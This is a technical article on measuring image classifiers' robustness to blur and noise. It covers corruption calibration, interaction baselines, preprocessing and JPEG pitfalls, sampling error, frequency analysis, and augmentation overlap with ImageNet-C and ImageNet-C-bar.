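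Using an image-quality measure takes less work. The tester could, for example, adjust blur and noise until both give the same average SSIM. But images of equal measured quality may not be equally hard for a classifier. *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* (Drenkow and Unberath, 2025) compared four quality measures with the accuracy of three networks on the 75 corrupted sets of ImageNet-C. The rank correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.43. For single images, the measures were hardly better than guessing at predicting whether a network would be right. Unlike SSIM, these measures score an image without its clean original, so SSIM may do better, but a tester shouldn't assume so.

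The remaining option is to match corruptions by classifier error. Corruptions with the same severity number can do different amounts of harm. In *SwordBench*, Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, and shot noise only from severity 4. A tester can instead strengthen each corruption until a reference classifier's accuracy falls to chosen levels, such as 70%, 60% and 50%. The resulting strengths depend on the reference classifier, since one trained on noisy images would need much stronger noise to reach the same error. The test also cannot show whether the reference classifier itself is more sensitive to blur or to noise, because the calibration has made its error equal on both.

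If the test isn't meant for a particular camera, it seems best to use human recognition to set the maximum strength and a reference classifier to space the strengths below it. Quality scores are still useful for describing the images.

### A phone camera in dim light

Diamond and colleagues ran an early test with measured blur and noise in 2017. They calibrated the rear camera of a Nexus 5 phone. Because a lens blurs more towards the edge of the picture, they divided the frame into blocks and estimated a separate kernel for each. They selected three kernels, from the centre, an off-axis region and the periphery, and combined each with the noise for six light levels. They applied every combination to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and classified the results with Inception-v4, one of the strongest networks of the time, without retraining it.

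The table gives its top-1 accuracy in per cent. Lux is a unit of illumination, and less light means more noise.

| Light level | No blur | Centre kernel | Off-axis kernel | Periphery kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 lux | 45.5 | 47.4 | 43.7 | 19.7 |
| 6 lux | 63.6 | 64.0 | 61.1 | 37.7 |
| 12 lux | 71.3 | 71.5 | 69.4 | 53.3 |
| 24 lux | 75.0 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 61.6 |
| 48 lux | 77.0 | 76.5 | 74.8 | 64.9 |
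| 96 lux | 78.1 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 66.4 |
| No noise | 80.2 | 78.0 | 76.5 | 67.6 |

Accuracy averages 65.2% over all 28 cells but is only 19.7% in the worst one. The column averages also hide differences between noise levels. They are nearly equal without blur (70.1%) and with the centre kernel (69.9%), but the kernel lowers accuracy by 2.2 points without noise and raises it by 1.8 points at 3 lux. The cause of this gain is unclear. It cannot come from smoothing the noise, because the corruption model adds the noise after the blur.

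The table also shows how to match blur and noise by the error they cause. The periphery kernel alone lowers accuracy to 67.6%, and noise alone would lower it to the same level at about 9 lux, between the rows for 6 and 12 lux.

These figures are for classifiers that are now outdated, and they come from simulated pictures rather than photographs taken in the dark. A Nexus 5 photograph is over 3,000 pixels wide, while a typical ImageNet picture is only a few hundred. If each ImageNet pixel received the blur and noise of one sensor pixel, the test corresponds to a small crop from the phone's picture. Shrinking a whole photograph to the classifier's input size would average away much of the blur and noise.

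### Whether blur and noise do more harm together

Let $A$ be the accuracy in a cell of the grid. The interaction is

$$I=A(\text{clean})-A(\text{blur})-A(\text{noise})+A(\text{both}).$$

It is zero if the loss from both corruptions equals the sum of the two separate losses, and negative if the combination is worse than that. For the periphery kernel at 3 lux,

$$I=80.20-67.57-45.54+19.65=-13.26.$$

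Blur alone costs 12.6 points and noise alone 34.7, which add up to 47.3. Together they cost 60.6.

This baseline assumes that noise lowers accuracy by the same number of percentage points whether or not the image is blurred. That can't hold for strong corruptions. If two corruptions each lower accuracy by 50 points from a starting value of 80%, the predicted accuracy under both is −20%.

The product baseline avoids negative predictions:

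$$A(\text{both})\approx\frac{A(\text{blur})\,A(\text{noise})}{A(\text{clean})}.$$

It assumes that corruption never turns a wrong answer into a right one and that, among the images the classifier gets right when they are clean, blur and noise cause errors independently. Blur would then preserve the same fraction of correct answers on noisy images as on clean ones. For the periphery kernel at 3 lux, this gives a predicted accuracy of 67.57 × 45.54 / 80.20 = 38.4%, nearly twice the measured 19.7%.

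The next table gives the difference between the measured accuracy and each baseline, in percentage points. A negative number means that the combination lowered accuracy more than the baseline predicts.

| Light level | Interaction, centre | Interaction, off-axis | Interaction, periphery | Measured minus product, centre | Measured minus product, off-axis | Measured minus product, periphery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
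| 3 lux | +4.0 | +1.9 | −13.3 | +3.1 | +0.3 | −18.7 |
| 6 lux | +2.6 | +1.2 | −13.3 | +2.2 | +0.5 | −15.9 |
| 12 lux | +2.4 | +1.9 | −5.4 | +2.2 | +1.4 | −6.8 |
| 24 lux | +2.0 | +1.8 | −0.8 | +1.9 | +1.6 | −1.6 |
| 48 lux | +1.7 | +1.5 | +0.6 | +1.6 | +1.4 | +0.1 |
| 96 lux | +1.3 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +1.3 | +1.1 | +0.6 |

The main result is the same under both baselines. Strong blur and strong noise together do far more damage than their separate effects suggest, while mild blur and mild noise together do slightly less. The strong combination probably does so much damage because the periphery kernel weakens fine detail and the noise then masks what remains.

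Differences in difficulty between images are enough to explain the small positive values. Suppose a classifier gets all clean images right. It still gets half of them right under any corruption, and it gets each of the others right with probability 0.2 under each corruption, independently. Accuracy is then 60% under either corruption alone, so the product baseline is 36%. Accuracy under both together is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 52%, even though the corruptions do not interact in any single image. Because such differences push measured accuracy above the product baseline, the shortfall of 18.7 points is more striking.

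The size of an interaction also depends on how accuracy is scored. Diamond and colleagues also report top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses. The interaction for the periphery kernel at 3 lux is −24.6 points with top-5 scoring instead of −13.3, so the sign of an interaction is safer to compare across studies than its size.

### Tests with more than two corruptions

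The number of combinations grows quickly. In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) combined speckle noise, glass blur, brightness and pixelation at six levels each, again counting zero as a level. They tested the image classifier CaiT-S36 on all $6^4=1{,}296$ combinations with 10,000 images.

Many of these combinations make the image unrecognizable, so a failure on them means little. Arif and colleagues look for combinations that greatly lower accuracy while keeping the images similar to the originals, as measured by SSIM or by a distance between the two sets of images. They keep a combination if no other does at least as well on both measures and better on one. The combinations they keep have between one and four active corruptions, so testing only single corruptions would have missed some of the most informative failures.

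They also developed a search that finds these combinations without testing everything. Across image, text and code benchmarks, it had to test between 36% and 89% of the full set. This reduction is modest, and a grid of one blur and one noise is small enough to test in full. Plotting lost accuracy against similarity is useful even for such a grid, because it shows which cells people should inspect first.

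Varying the order of the corruptions adds more combinations to test. *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness* (2023) tests all 30 ordered pairs of six corruptions, plus 130 longer chains, on networks trained on each corruption only separately. The convolution-plus-noise model fixes the order, which also fixes the spectrum of the noise, so each pair of strengths needs only one test condition.

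### Errors in the image processing

Small programming choices can change the strength of a corruption without changing its name.

Clipping weakens strong noise considerably. For a mid-grey pixel and $\sigma=0.5$, the change after clipping has a standard deviation of only 0.36, so a report should state both $\sigma$ and the measured change. Leaving out the clipping is worse, since the classifier then receives values that no image file can hold. If the program converts these values to 8 bits, they may wrap around. For example, 1.02 becomes 260, which is stored as 4, so a white pixel turns almost black.

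Rounding to 8 bits rarely matters for strong corruptions, because it adds an error with a standard deviation of only about 0.001, compared with 0.08 for the weakest noise in ImageNet-C. Classifiers also tolerate rounding well. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, found that the network VGG-19 kept its answer for most ImageNet pictures even with as few as 3 bits, provided that the rounding errors were spread over neighbouring pixels. For corruptions very close to the identity, however, rounding can remove most of the corruption. If the clean image comes from an 8-bit file and $\sigma=0.001$, rounding restores about 95% of the pixel values exactly.

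Halving the width and height of a corrupted image by averaging blocks of four pixels halves the standard deviation of white noise and reduces a blur 6 pixels wide to about 3 pixels. To imitate a camera, a program should corrupt the full-size picture and then shrink it. For a controlled test, resizing first is simpler because the classifier then receives the corruption at its stated strength. Input size also limits comparisons between datasets, since a 3 × 3 kernel spans 9% of the width of a CIFAR-10 image but 1.3% of the width of a 224-pixel image. In the 2018 draft of their paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich say that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict robustness on larger ones.

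Normalisation is the easiest step to get wrong. Most classifiers subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation, which for ImageNet is about 0.225. If a program adds noise with $\sigma=0.1$ after this step, the noise is equivalent to $\sigma=0.0225$ on the original scale, less than a quarter of the intended strength. If the program then clips the result to between 0 and 1, every value below its channel's mean becomes equal to that mean.

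Cohen and Gilmore (2026), in *ConwayNet*, describe a safe order: scale pixel values to between 0 and 1, corrupt, clip, round to 8 bits, then normalise. They also generated their own corruptions for two datasets that already had published corrupted versions and checked that the results agreed. This check takes little effort and would catch most of the errors above.

Some noise formulas also change the image in another way. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) correctly applies its corruptions before the normal preprocessing, but it defines noise as a mixture $(1-p)x+pN$ of the image $x$ and a random picture $N$. At $p=0.5$, the mixture also halves the contrast of the image. This suits a study of whether models need the picture at all, but in a test of sensor noise it would make the effect of the noise hard to separate from the effect of lower contrast.

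### JPEG compression of the test files

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C as JPEG files. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an ordinary InceptionV3 and their noise-trained version ($\sigma$ up to 0.4). They ran both networks on these files and on images that they corrupted in memory with the benchmark's own code. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network reached 57% accuracy on the images corrupted in memory and 10% on the files, although people can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images.

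The table shows accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five severities. The file figures for fog and contrast are averages of the results that Ford and colleagues list for each severity.

| Corruption | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
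| Impulse noise | 38.0 | 66.4 | 34.7 | 37.7 |
| Defocus blur | 40.3 | 43.4 | 31.1 | 32.9 |
| Glass blur | 26.4 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 29.8 |
| Zoom blur | 31.6 | 33.0 | 30.1 | 33.1 |
| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

Compression lowers the scores and also changes the measured effects of training on noise. When the corruptions are applied in memory, noise training raises accuracy on Gaussian noise by 27 points and lowers it on fog and contrast by 6. On the compressed files, the gain shrinks to 4 points and the losses disappear. Researchers could reach opposite conclusions about whether noise training has side effects, depending on which version they tested.

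Ford and colleagues attribute the gap to JPEG artefacts. JPEG stores each small block of the picture as a sum of waves and rounds the waves' heights, mostly for waves that carry fine detail. White noise has much of its power in these waves, so compression replaces part of the noise with a different pattern. Training on plain Gaussian noise did not prepare the network for that pattern.

A test can be valid with or without JPEG compression. Phones usually save JPEG files, so a test of a phone application might well include compression, preferably as a separate step with a stated quality setting. To measure only blur and noise, the program should pass the images directly to the classifier or save them in a lossless format. The images in the published corrupted version of CIFAR-10 were not saved as JPEGs, so compression does not affect its blur and noise results.

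### Sampling error and repeated draws

A measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ images has a 95% interval of about

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At 60% accuracy on 50,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50,000) = 0.0043, or ±0.4 percentage points. It is ±1.0 point with 10,000 images and ±3.0 points with 1,000.

An interaction combines four accuracies and is less certain. If the four cells in the Nexus 5 test came from separate sets of images, the interval for the periphery kernel would be about ±0.8 points. The interaction of −13.3 is far outside that interval, but those at 24, 48 and 96 lux are too close to its limit to interpret. Since all cells use the same images, a tester can estimate the uncertainty better by scoring each answer 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, computing the interaction for each image, and taking the standard error of those values.

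The same applies to comparisons between classifiers. Suppose that on 50,000 images, only network A is right on 2,600, only network B is right on 2,400, and they are both right or both wrong on the rest. A leads by 0.4 percentage points. The standard error of the lead is about √5,000 / 50,000, or 0.14 points, so the interval is ±0.28 and the lead is probably real. If each network were tested on a separate set of 50,000 images, the interval would be about ±0.6 at 60% accuracy, too wide to tell whether A is better. This is a good reason to test every network on the same corrupted images.

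New draws of the noise help less than one might expect. Let $p_i$ be the probability, over noise draws, that the classifier gets image $i$ right. The variance for one image splits into two parts:

$$p(1-p)=\mathbb E\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big]+\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

Repeating the noise reduces the variation from the random draws but not the variation from the choice of images, so ten draws on 50,000 images give a less precise estimate than one draw on each of 500,000 images. Ford and colleagues ran ten trials at each noise level for some of their tests and plotted the standard deviation, which reflects only the variation from the draws.

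A test with random kernels needs more repeats if all images in a run share one kernel. Suppose ten kernels of the same nominal strength give accuracies with a standard deviation of 5 points. The 95% interval for the average over kernels is then about ±3.6 points, however many images the test uses. Drawing a separate kernel for each image makes the average far more precise, but the tester should save the kernels to find out later which ones led to errors.

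A study needs to train its network repeatedly only if it makes a claim about a training method, rather than testing one finished network. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained their network ten times for each noise setting.

### The noise strength that changes a prediction

Accuracy at fixed strengths depends on which strengths the tester picked. An alternative is to ask how much noise each image can take. Franceschi and colleagues define the robustness of a classifier $f$ at an image $x$ as the smallest noise that changes its answer with at least a chosen probability $\varepsilon$. In terms of $\sigma$, and with clipping, this is

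$$s_\varepsilon(x)=\min\big\{\sigma:\ P_n\big(f(\mathrm{clip}(x+\sigma n))\ne f(x)\big)\ge\varepsilon\big\}.$$

The score is the median of $s_\varepsilon(x)$ over the test images. It is in units of noise and requires no list of severities. A tester can also replace $x$ inside the clip with $k*x$ and plot the median for each blur, which shows how much tolerance to noise remains as the blur increases. If the blur alone changes the classifier's answer, the value for that image is 0.

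A classifier that gives every picture the same label would have infinite tolerance, because its answer never changes. Ford and colleagues avoid this by counting errors instead of changes, with $\varepsilon=0.01$, and by assigning a value of 0 to any image the network misclassifies without noise. Reports of either measure should also give the accuracy on clean images.

The choice of $\varepsilon$ matters more than it seems. Imagine a flat boundary between two labels at distance $d$ from the image. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary counts, and it is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. Without clipping, the probability of crossing is therefore $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and

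$$s_\varepsilon=\frac{d}{-\Phi^{-1}(\varepsilon)}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.01$ this gives $s=d/2.33$. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ no noise is strong enough, because a flat boundary always leaves more than half of the noisy images on the original side. Real networks have many labels and curved boundaries, so half of the noisy images can change label, but the result then depends more on the network's behaviour far from the image.

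The formula also explains much of the gap between random noise and computed attacks. Ford and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with a 1% error rate at $\sigma=0.1$ on CIFAR-10-sized images, which have 3,072 values. The typical noise vector has length $0.1\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.5$, but the nearest error is only 0.23 from the image. They found that several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks roughly followed this relationship on most test images.

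Measuring a small $\varepsilon$ takes many draws. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, 100 draws have a 37% chance of containing no change, and 1,000 draws contain about 10 changes, give or take 3. Trying ten strengths with 1,000 draws each on 1,000 images takes 10 million predictions, more than five times as many as the full grid of 36 cells on 50,000 images. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, 100 draws give the same expected number of changes as 1,000 draws at $\varepsilon=0.01$, with a tenth as many predictions.

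## Checking which benchmark corruptions the model covers

Researchers often want to compare the results of a blur-and-noise test with published ImageNet-C scores. How well the two agree depends partly on how many of the benchmark's 15 corruptions have the form $y=\mathrm{clip}(k*x+\sigma n)$. The ImageNet-C paper describes each corruption in only about a sentence, so the code is a better guide.

YAMLE, a machine-learning library, includes an adapted copy of the functions that Hendrycks and Dietterich released. YAMLE's developers rewrote motion blur and glass blur, and their versions of fog and frost stop with an error on 224-pixel images. The copy still includes the settings for ImageNet-sized images, and the table gives those for severities 1 and 5.

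| Corruption | What the code does | Severity 1 → 5 | Fits the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Adds white noise | $\sigma$ = 0.08 → 0.38 | Yes, with $k=\delta$ |
| Defocus blur | Convolves with a disk | Radius 3 → 10 pixels | Yes, with $\sigma=0$ |
| Motion blur | Convolves with a line at a random angle | Line 21 → 41 pixels long | Yes, with $\sigma=0$ |
| Shot noise | Replaces each value by a random photon count | 60 → 3 photons for white | If $\sigma$ depends on brightness |
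| Contrast | Moves each pixel towards the image's mean | Keeps 40% → 5% of the contrast | If the kernel spans the whole image |
| Zoom blur | Averages enlarged copies | Up to about 10% → 30% larger | If the kernel varies with position |
| Pixelation | Shrinks the image, then enlarges it in blocks | To 60% → 25% of its width | With an added sampling step |
| Impulse noise | Sets random values to 0 or 1 | 3% → 27% of values | No |
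| Glass blur | Blurs, swaps nearby pixels, blurs again | Swaps up to 1 → 4 pixels apart | No |
| Snow | Whitens the picture and adds streaked flakes | Weight of the original colours 0.8 → 0.55 | No |
| Frost | Adds a photograph of frost | Weight of the frost 0.4 → 0.75 | No |
| Fog | Fades the picture and adds a cloud pattern | Keeps about 40% → 25% of the contrast | No |
| Brightness | Raises each pixel's brightest colour channel and scales the others with it | By 0.1 → 0.5 | No |
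| Elastic | Stretches the picture and jitters its pixels | See below | No |
| JPEG | Compresses the file | Quality 25 → 7 | No |

### Corruptions that fit exactly

The table gives the strengths of Gaussian noise on a scale where white is 1, but the benchmark's package takes pixel values from 0 to 255, according to PyPI's *ImageNet-C Corruption Functions*. The functions divide these values by 255, so a program that passes in values from 0 to 1 gets noise on an almost black picture.

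Defocus and motion blur are convolutions, but their kernels are far from the identity kernel $\delta$. Even at severity 1, the defocus kernel is a disk of radius 3 that covers 29 pixels, so its central weight is only about 0.03, compared with 1 for $\delta$. A classifier's accuracy under weak 3 × 3 kernels is therefore poor evidence of how it will do on the benchmark's defocus blur.

These two blurs fit the model because the benchmark, like the model, simplifies blur by applying one kernel to the whole picture. *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation* (2022) criticises ImageNet-C for this and uses depth information to blur distant objects less when the camera moves. So a match between the model and ImageNet-C is not evidence that either is realistic.

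### Corruptions that fit after a change

For shot noise, the code draws a Poisson count with mean $cx$ and divides it by $c$, the average number of photons from a white pixel, so the noise has variance $x/c$. The standard deviation is 0.09 at severity 1 and 0.41 at severity 5 for a mid-grey pixel, and 0.04 and 0.18 for a dark pixel of 0.1. Letting $\sigma$ vary with brightness reproduces these standard deviations but not the shape of the distribution. At severity 5, $c$ is 3, so after clipping each value can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

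Contrast reduction turns out to be a blend of the identity with a very wide blur. If $\bar x$ is the mean of a colour channel, the code computes

$$c\,x+(1-c)\,\bar x,$$

which is the blend $(1-t)\delta+tb$ with $t=1-c$ and a kernel $b$ that averages the whole image. Its frequency response is 1 for the mean and $c$ for every other wave. At severity 5, $c$ is 0.05, so the full range from black to white shrinks to about 13 of the 256 grey levels.

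Zoom blur is also a weighted sum of pixels, but the weights change across the picture. The centre stays sharp, while a point 100 pixels away from it spreads over about 30 pixels at severity 5. Pixelation at severity 5 gives all 16 pixels of a 4 × 4 block the same average, whereas a convolution would compute a separate average around each pixel.

### Corruptions that do not fit

Impulse noise can match Gaussian noise in size without resembling it. On a mid-grey area at severity 5, the root-mean-square change is $\sqrt{0.27\times0.5^2}=0.26$, the same as for Gaussian noise at severity 4 before clipping. But 73% of the values stay the same, and the rest become black or white.

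Glass blur is partly a convolution. If each pixel takes its value from a random neighbour, the average over many runs is roughly a blurred image. A single run differs from that average by a random error that is large at edges and zero where the image is uniform. The second blur then smooths this error. The model covers fog's contrast reduction but not the smooth random pattern it adds.

The elastic transformation distorts images differently at low and high severities. It mainly stretches the whole picture at severities 1 and 2, moving three reference points by up to 22 and 45 pixels respectively. From severity 3, it moves those points by at most 4 pixels and instead jitters individual pixels by one or two. A network's accuracy could therefore rise between severities 2 and 3 even if nothing is wrong with the test.

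Three of the 15 corruptions fit the noise-and-convolution model exactly, and four more fit after a change. An ordinary ResNet-50 has an average corruption error of 78 on those three, close to its mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 on all 15. The two averages may be further apart with a different training method, since training on noise improves accuracy on some corruptions and lowers it on others.

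### The frequency content of a corruption

Yin and colleagues explain these uneven effects by the frequencies that each corruption changes. They subtract the clean image from the corrupted one, split the difference into waves and average the height of each wave over many images. For the convolution-plus-noise model before clipping, the difference at frequency $\omega$ is

$$\hat y(\omega)-\hat x(\omega)=\big(K(\omega)-1\big)\,\hat x(\omega)+\sigma\,\hat n(\omega),$$

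where a hat marks the height of a wave. The noise term is white. Defocus blur leaves the slowest waves almost intact, because $K$ is close to 1 there, and removes most of the fast ones. Contrast reduction multiplies every wave except the mean by the same $c$, so the difference has the spectrum of the photograph itself, which is strongest in slow waves.

The measured spectra of corrupted CIFAR-10 images follow this pattern, and fog also has most of its strength at low frequencies. Yin and colleagues use "high-frequency" to mean high-frequency relative to photographs, so even white noise counts.

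They also reduce each spectrum to one number, the share of the squared difference that passes a high-pass filter. The filter keeps a 27 × 27 square of the 32 × 32 frequencies, so white noise scores about 0.71. The square is centred on the wave that alternates fastest in both directions, so it leaves out fine vertical stripes, which alternate quickly from left to right but not at all from top to bottom. The number is therefore a rough guide for corruptions with a strong direction, such as motion blur.

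### How to make a Fourier heat map

A Fourier heat map shows which waves a particular classifier is sensitive to. Yin and colleagues make one as follows:

1. Take a striped pattern with a single frequency and direction, scaled to length 1.
2. Multiply it by a fixed length $v$ and a random sign, and add it to each colour channel of a test image.
3. Classify many images altered in this way and record the error rate.
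4. Repeat for the other frequencies and plot the error rates on a grid, with the slowest waves in the middle.

For CIFAR-10 they used $v=4$ and 1,000 images. A 32 × 32 grid contains 514 distinct waves, because most positions have a mirror image that represents the same wave. For ImageNet they used $v=15.7$, the whole validation set and only the lowest 63 × 63 frequencies. That still takes 1,985 waves and about 99 million predictions per classifier, about 55 times as many as the grid of 36 blur and noise levels described earlier.

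A network trained normally was sensitive to all but the lowest-frequency waves. On CIFAR-10, noise training and adversarial training had the same effects as in the earlier test with filtered noise. Noise training also had these effects on ImageNet.

On ImageNet, some single waves with an L2 norm of 15.7 cut accuracy below 30%, although their root-mean-square change is at most 0.07, less than that of the weakest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. White noise spreads its strength over all frequencies, so a noise test can miss this kind of weakness.

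### Why noise training can hurt in fog

Yin and colleagues' explanation starts from the fact that both slow waves (gradual changes of brightness) and fast waves (fine detail) help to identify objects. ImageNet classifiers that they trained and tested on images blurred into little more than blobs of colour were right over 30% of the time. Others reached 50% on images that kept only fine detail that people can barely see. Noise in the training images makes fine detail unreliable, so a network learns to rely more on gradual changes of brightness. Fog and low contrast weaken or distort those changes.

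In one test, images passed through a filter before reaching the network. Removing high frequencies raised accuracy under noise and blur but lowered it under fog and low contrast. Removing low frequencies lowered accuracy on all images, including clean ones, with the largest loss on images with high-frequency corruptions.

The table gives accuracies in per cent on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severities. The Gaussian noise used in training varied randomly in strength, up to 0.1. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations tuned for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations because the benchmark contains them. The last row covers all 15 corruptions in their test, which include speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.

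| Corruption | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68 | 92 | 83 | 78 |
| Impulse noise | 54 | 83 | 69 | 86 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 76 |
| Defocus blur | 85 | 84 | 84 | 92 |
| Motion blur | 81 | 77 | 80 | 85 |
| Pixelation | 73 | 90 | 85 | 71 |
| JPEG | 80 | 91 | 85 | 81 |
| Brightness | 95 | 92 | 87 | 96 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
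| Contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 95 |
| Average of 15 | 77 | 83 | 81 | 86 |

Noise training raised accuracy by 24 points on shot noise but lowered it by 18 in fog and 25 on low contrast. Whether this trade was worthwhile depends on the score used. Average accuracy rose by 6 points, but the mCE, computed here with the ordinary network as the baseline, fell only from 100 to 98. Adversarial training raised average accuracy by 4 points but worsened the mCE to 108. The mCE averages the ratio of the model's error to the baseline's error on each corruption. The ordinary network makes few errors in fog, so the increase from 10% to 28% under noise training nearly triples the ratio for that corruption.

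The loss in accuracy varies a lot between studies. Yin and colleagues quote Ford and colleagues' finding that adversarial training cut accuracy on the most severe contrast reduction from 85.66% to 55.29%. In Yin and colleagues' own table, the average loss on contrast is only 5 points. But their ordinary network averages 82% over all severities, less than the 85.66% quoted for the hardest one, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. In the ImageNet results described earlier, noise training also reduced accuracy by much less than on CIFAR-10, by 6 points or less on each of the two corruptions.

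### What the frequency account leaves unexplained

Noise training lowered accuracy on motion blur from 81% to 77%, even though motion blur removes fine detail and a network that relies less on fine detail should cope with it better. The account also doesn't explain why the noise-trained network lost 25 points on low contrast and the adversarially trained one lost 5, when both had become less sensitive to fast waves.

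The most serious exception is the fog-like noise described earlier. Training with it lowered accuracy in fog, even though the network's heat map showed less sensitivity to slow waves, as intended. Yin and colleagues suspect that a network can learn to ignore fast waves but cannot easily ignore slow ones, because slow waves carry so much of the information in photographs.

Additive noise may also have failed to help because it does not reproduce fog's loss of contrast. At CIFAR-10's image size, the fog code reduces contrast to between about 83% and 40% of the original. This would not explain why the noise did harm.

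Later work fits this reading. Saikia, Schmid and Brox (2021), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models*, trained one network on contrast changes and found that it became robust to low-frequency corruptions. They trained a second network for high frequencies, using Gaussian noise, Gaussian blur and a penalty on rough responses in the first layer. The penalty adds up the differences between neighbouring values in each map $F$ that the layer produces:

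$$\sum_{i,j}|F_{i,j+1}-F_{i,j}|+|F_{i+1,j}-F_{i,j}|.$$

On the 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding this penalty to AugMix training lowered the average error on corrupted images from 40.9% to 35.9% but raised the error on clean images from 11.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy improved on every high-frequency corruption and fell on brightness, contrast and fog. Saikia and colleagues therefore average the predictions of the two networks and report better results than from averaging an ordinary pair.

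Contrast reduction and Gaussian noise are both in ImageNet-C, so part of the improvement may come from training on test corruptions rather than from balancing the frequencies.

### Overlap that the names do not reveal

The usual precaution is to leave the benchmark's corruptions out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this isn't enough. They trained networks on images made by overlaying several altered copies of a CIFAR-10 picture, then tested them on motion blur. Networks trained with shifts and other geometric changes did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better.

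Averaging a picture with shifted copies of itself is a convolution. If two copies are shifted by 2 and 4 pixels, the kernel is (1/3, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/3). A network trained on such averages has been trained on a crude motion blur, although its list of augmentations includes no blur.

To measure resemblance, Mintun and colleagues take an ordinarily trained network and let $\phi(x)$ be the output of its last hidden layer. They describe an image change $t$ by its average effect on that output:

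$$f(t)=\mathbb E_x\big[\phi(t(x))-\phi(x)\big].$$

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

$$\min_{a}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb E_c[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where $a$ runs over random draws from the scheme and $c$ over random draws of the corruption. They used 100,000 draws for the augmentations and averaged over 100 images and 100 corruptions.

The formula uses the nearest draw because a few training images similar to a corruption are enough to keep the error on it low. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until the share of impulse noise was almost zero. The distance between the average augmentation and the average corruption grew steadily as that share fell, so it predicted the error poorly.

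Next they took nine simple image changes and trained a network on each of the 512 possible subsets. For 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. Brightness was a clear exception, perhaps because a single average over many images describes it poorly.

Solarising, an edit that can insert bright pixels, brought the training images closer to impulse noise and lowered the error on it. Training on patches of Gaussian noise also brought networks close to glass blur, which makes sense because glass blur's pixel swaps add something like noise. Similarity between the training images and the corruption may also explain why filters alone doubled accuracy on noise in PRIME, but nobody has measured the distance in that case.

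### ImageNet-C-bar

If data augmentation helps because it resembles the benchmark corruptions, the gains should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built 30 new corruptions from published image filters and noise patterns. They combined these into many candidate benchmarks, all about as hard as ImageNet-C for an ordinary network, and kept the ten corruptions that tended to lie farthest from ImageNet-C in the feature space they used. They fixed this procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed. The resulting benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboards, sparkles and several wave patterns.

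The table gives the plain average errors of ResNet-50 networks in per cent, with all corruptions applied in memory. Gains are reductions in error compared with ordinary training. The last column leaves out blue sample noise, which scatters dark pixels over the picture. Mintun and colleagues concede that this noise resembles impulse noise and that their distance measure did not reflect the resemblance.

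| Training | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, C-bar | Gain, ImageNet-C | Gain, C-bar | Gain, C-bar without blue sample noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Patches of Gaussian noise | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial Noise Training, 3 × 3 | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
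| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 | 4.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 | 6.7 |

AugMix and noise patches are practically tied on ImageNet-C, but on C-bar AugMix keeps 60% of its gain and noise patches keep 13%. Without blue sample noise, no method outside the AugMix and DeepAugment rows gains as much as one point. (Adversarial Noise Training and the two DeepAugment rows come from published networks with different training settings, so their gains are less exact.)

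C-bar is not simply harder than ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from other things, such as architecture or more training data. The networks' errors changed by between −3.4 and +1.1 points from ImageNet-C to C-bar, with no consistent increase.

### Resemblance or general robustness

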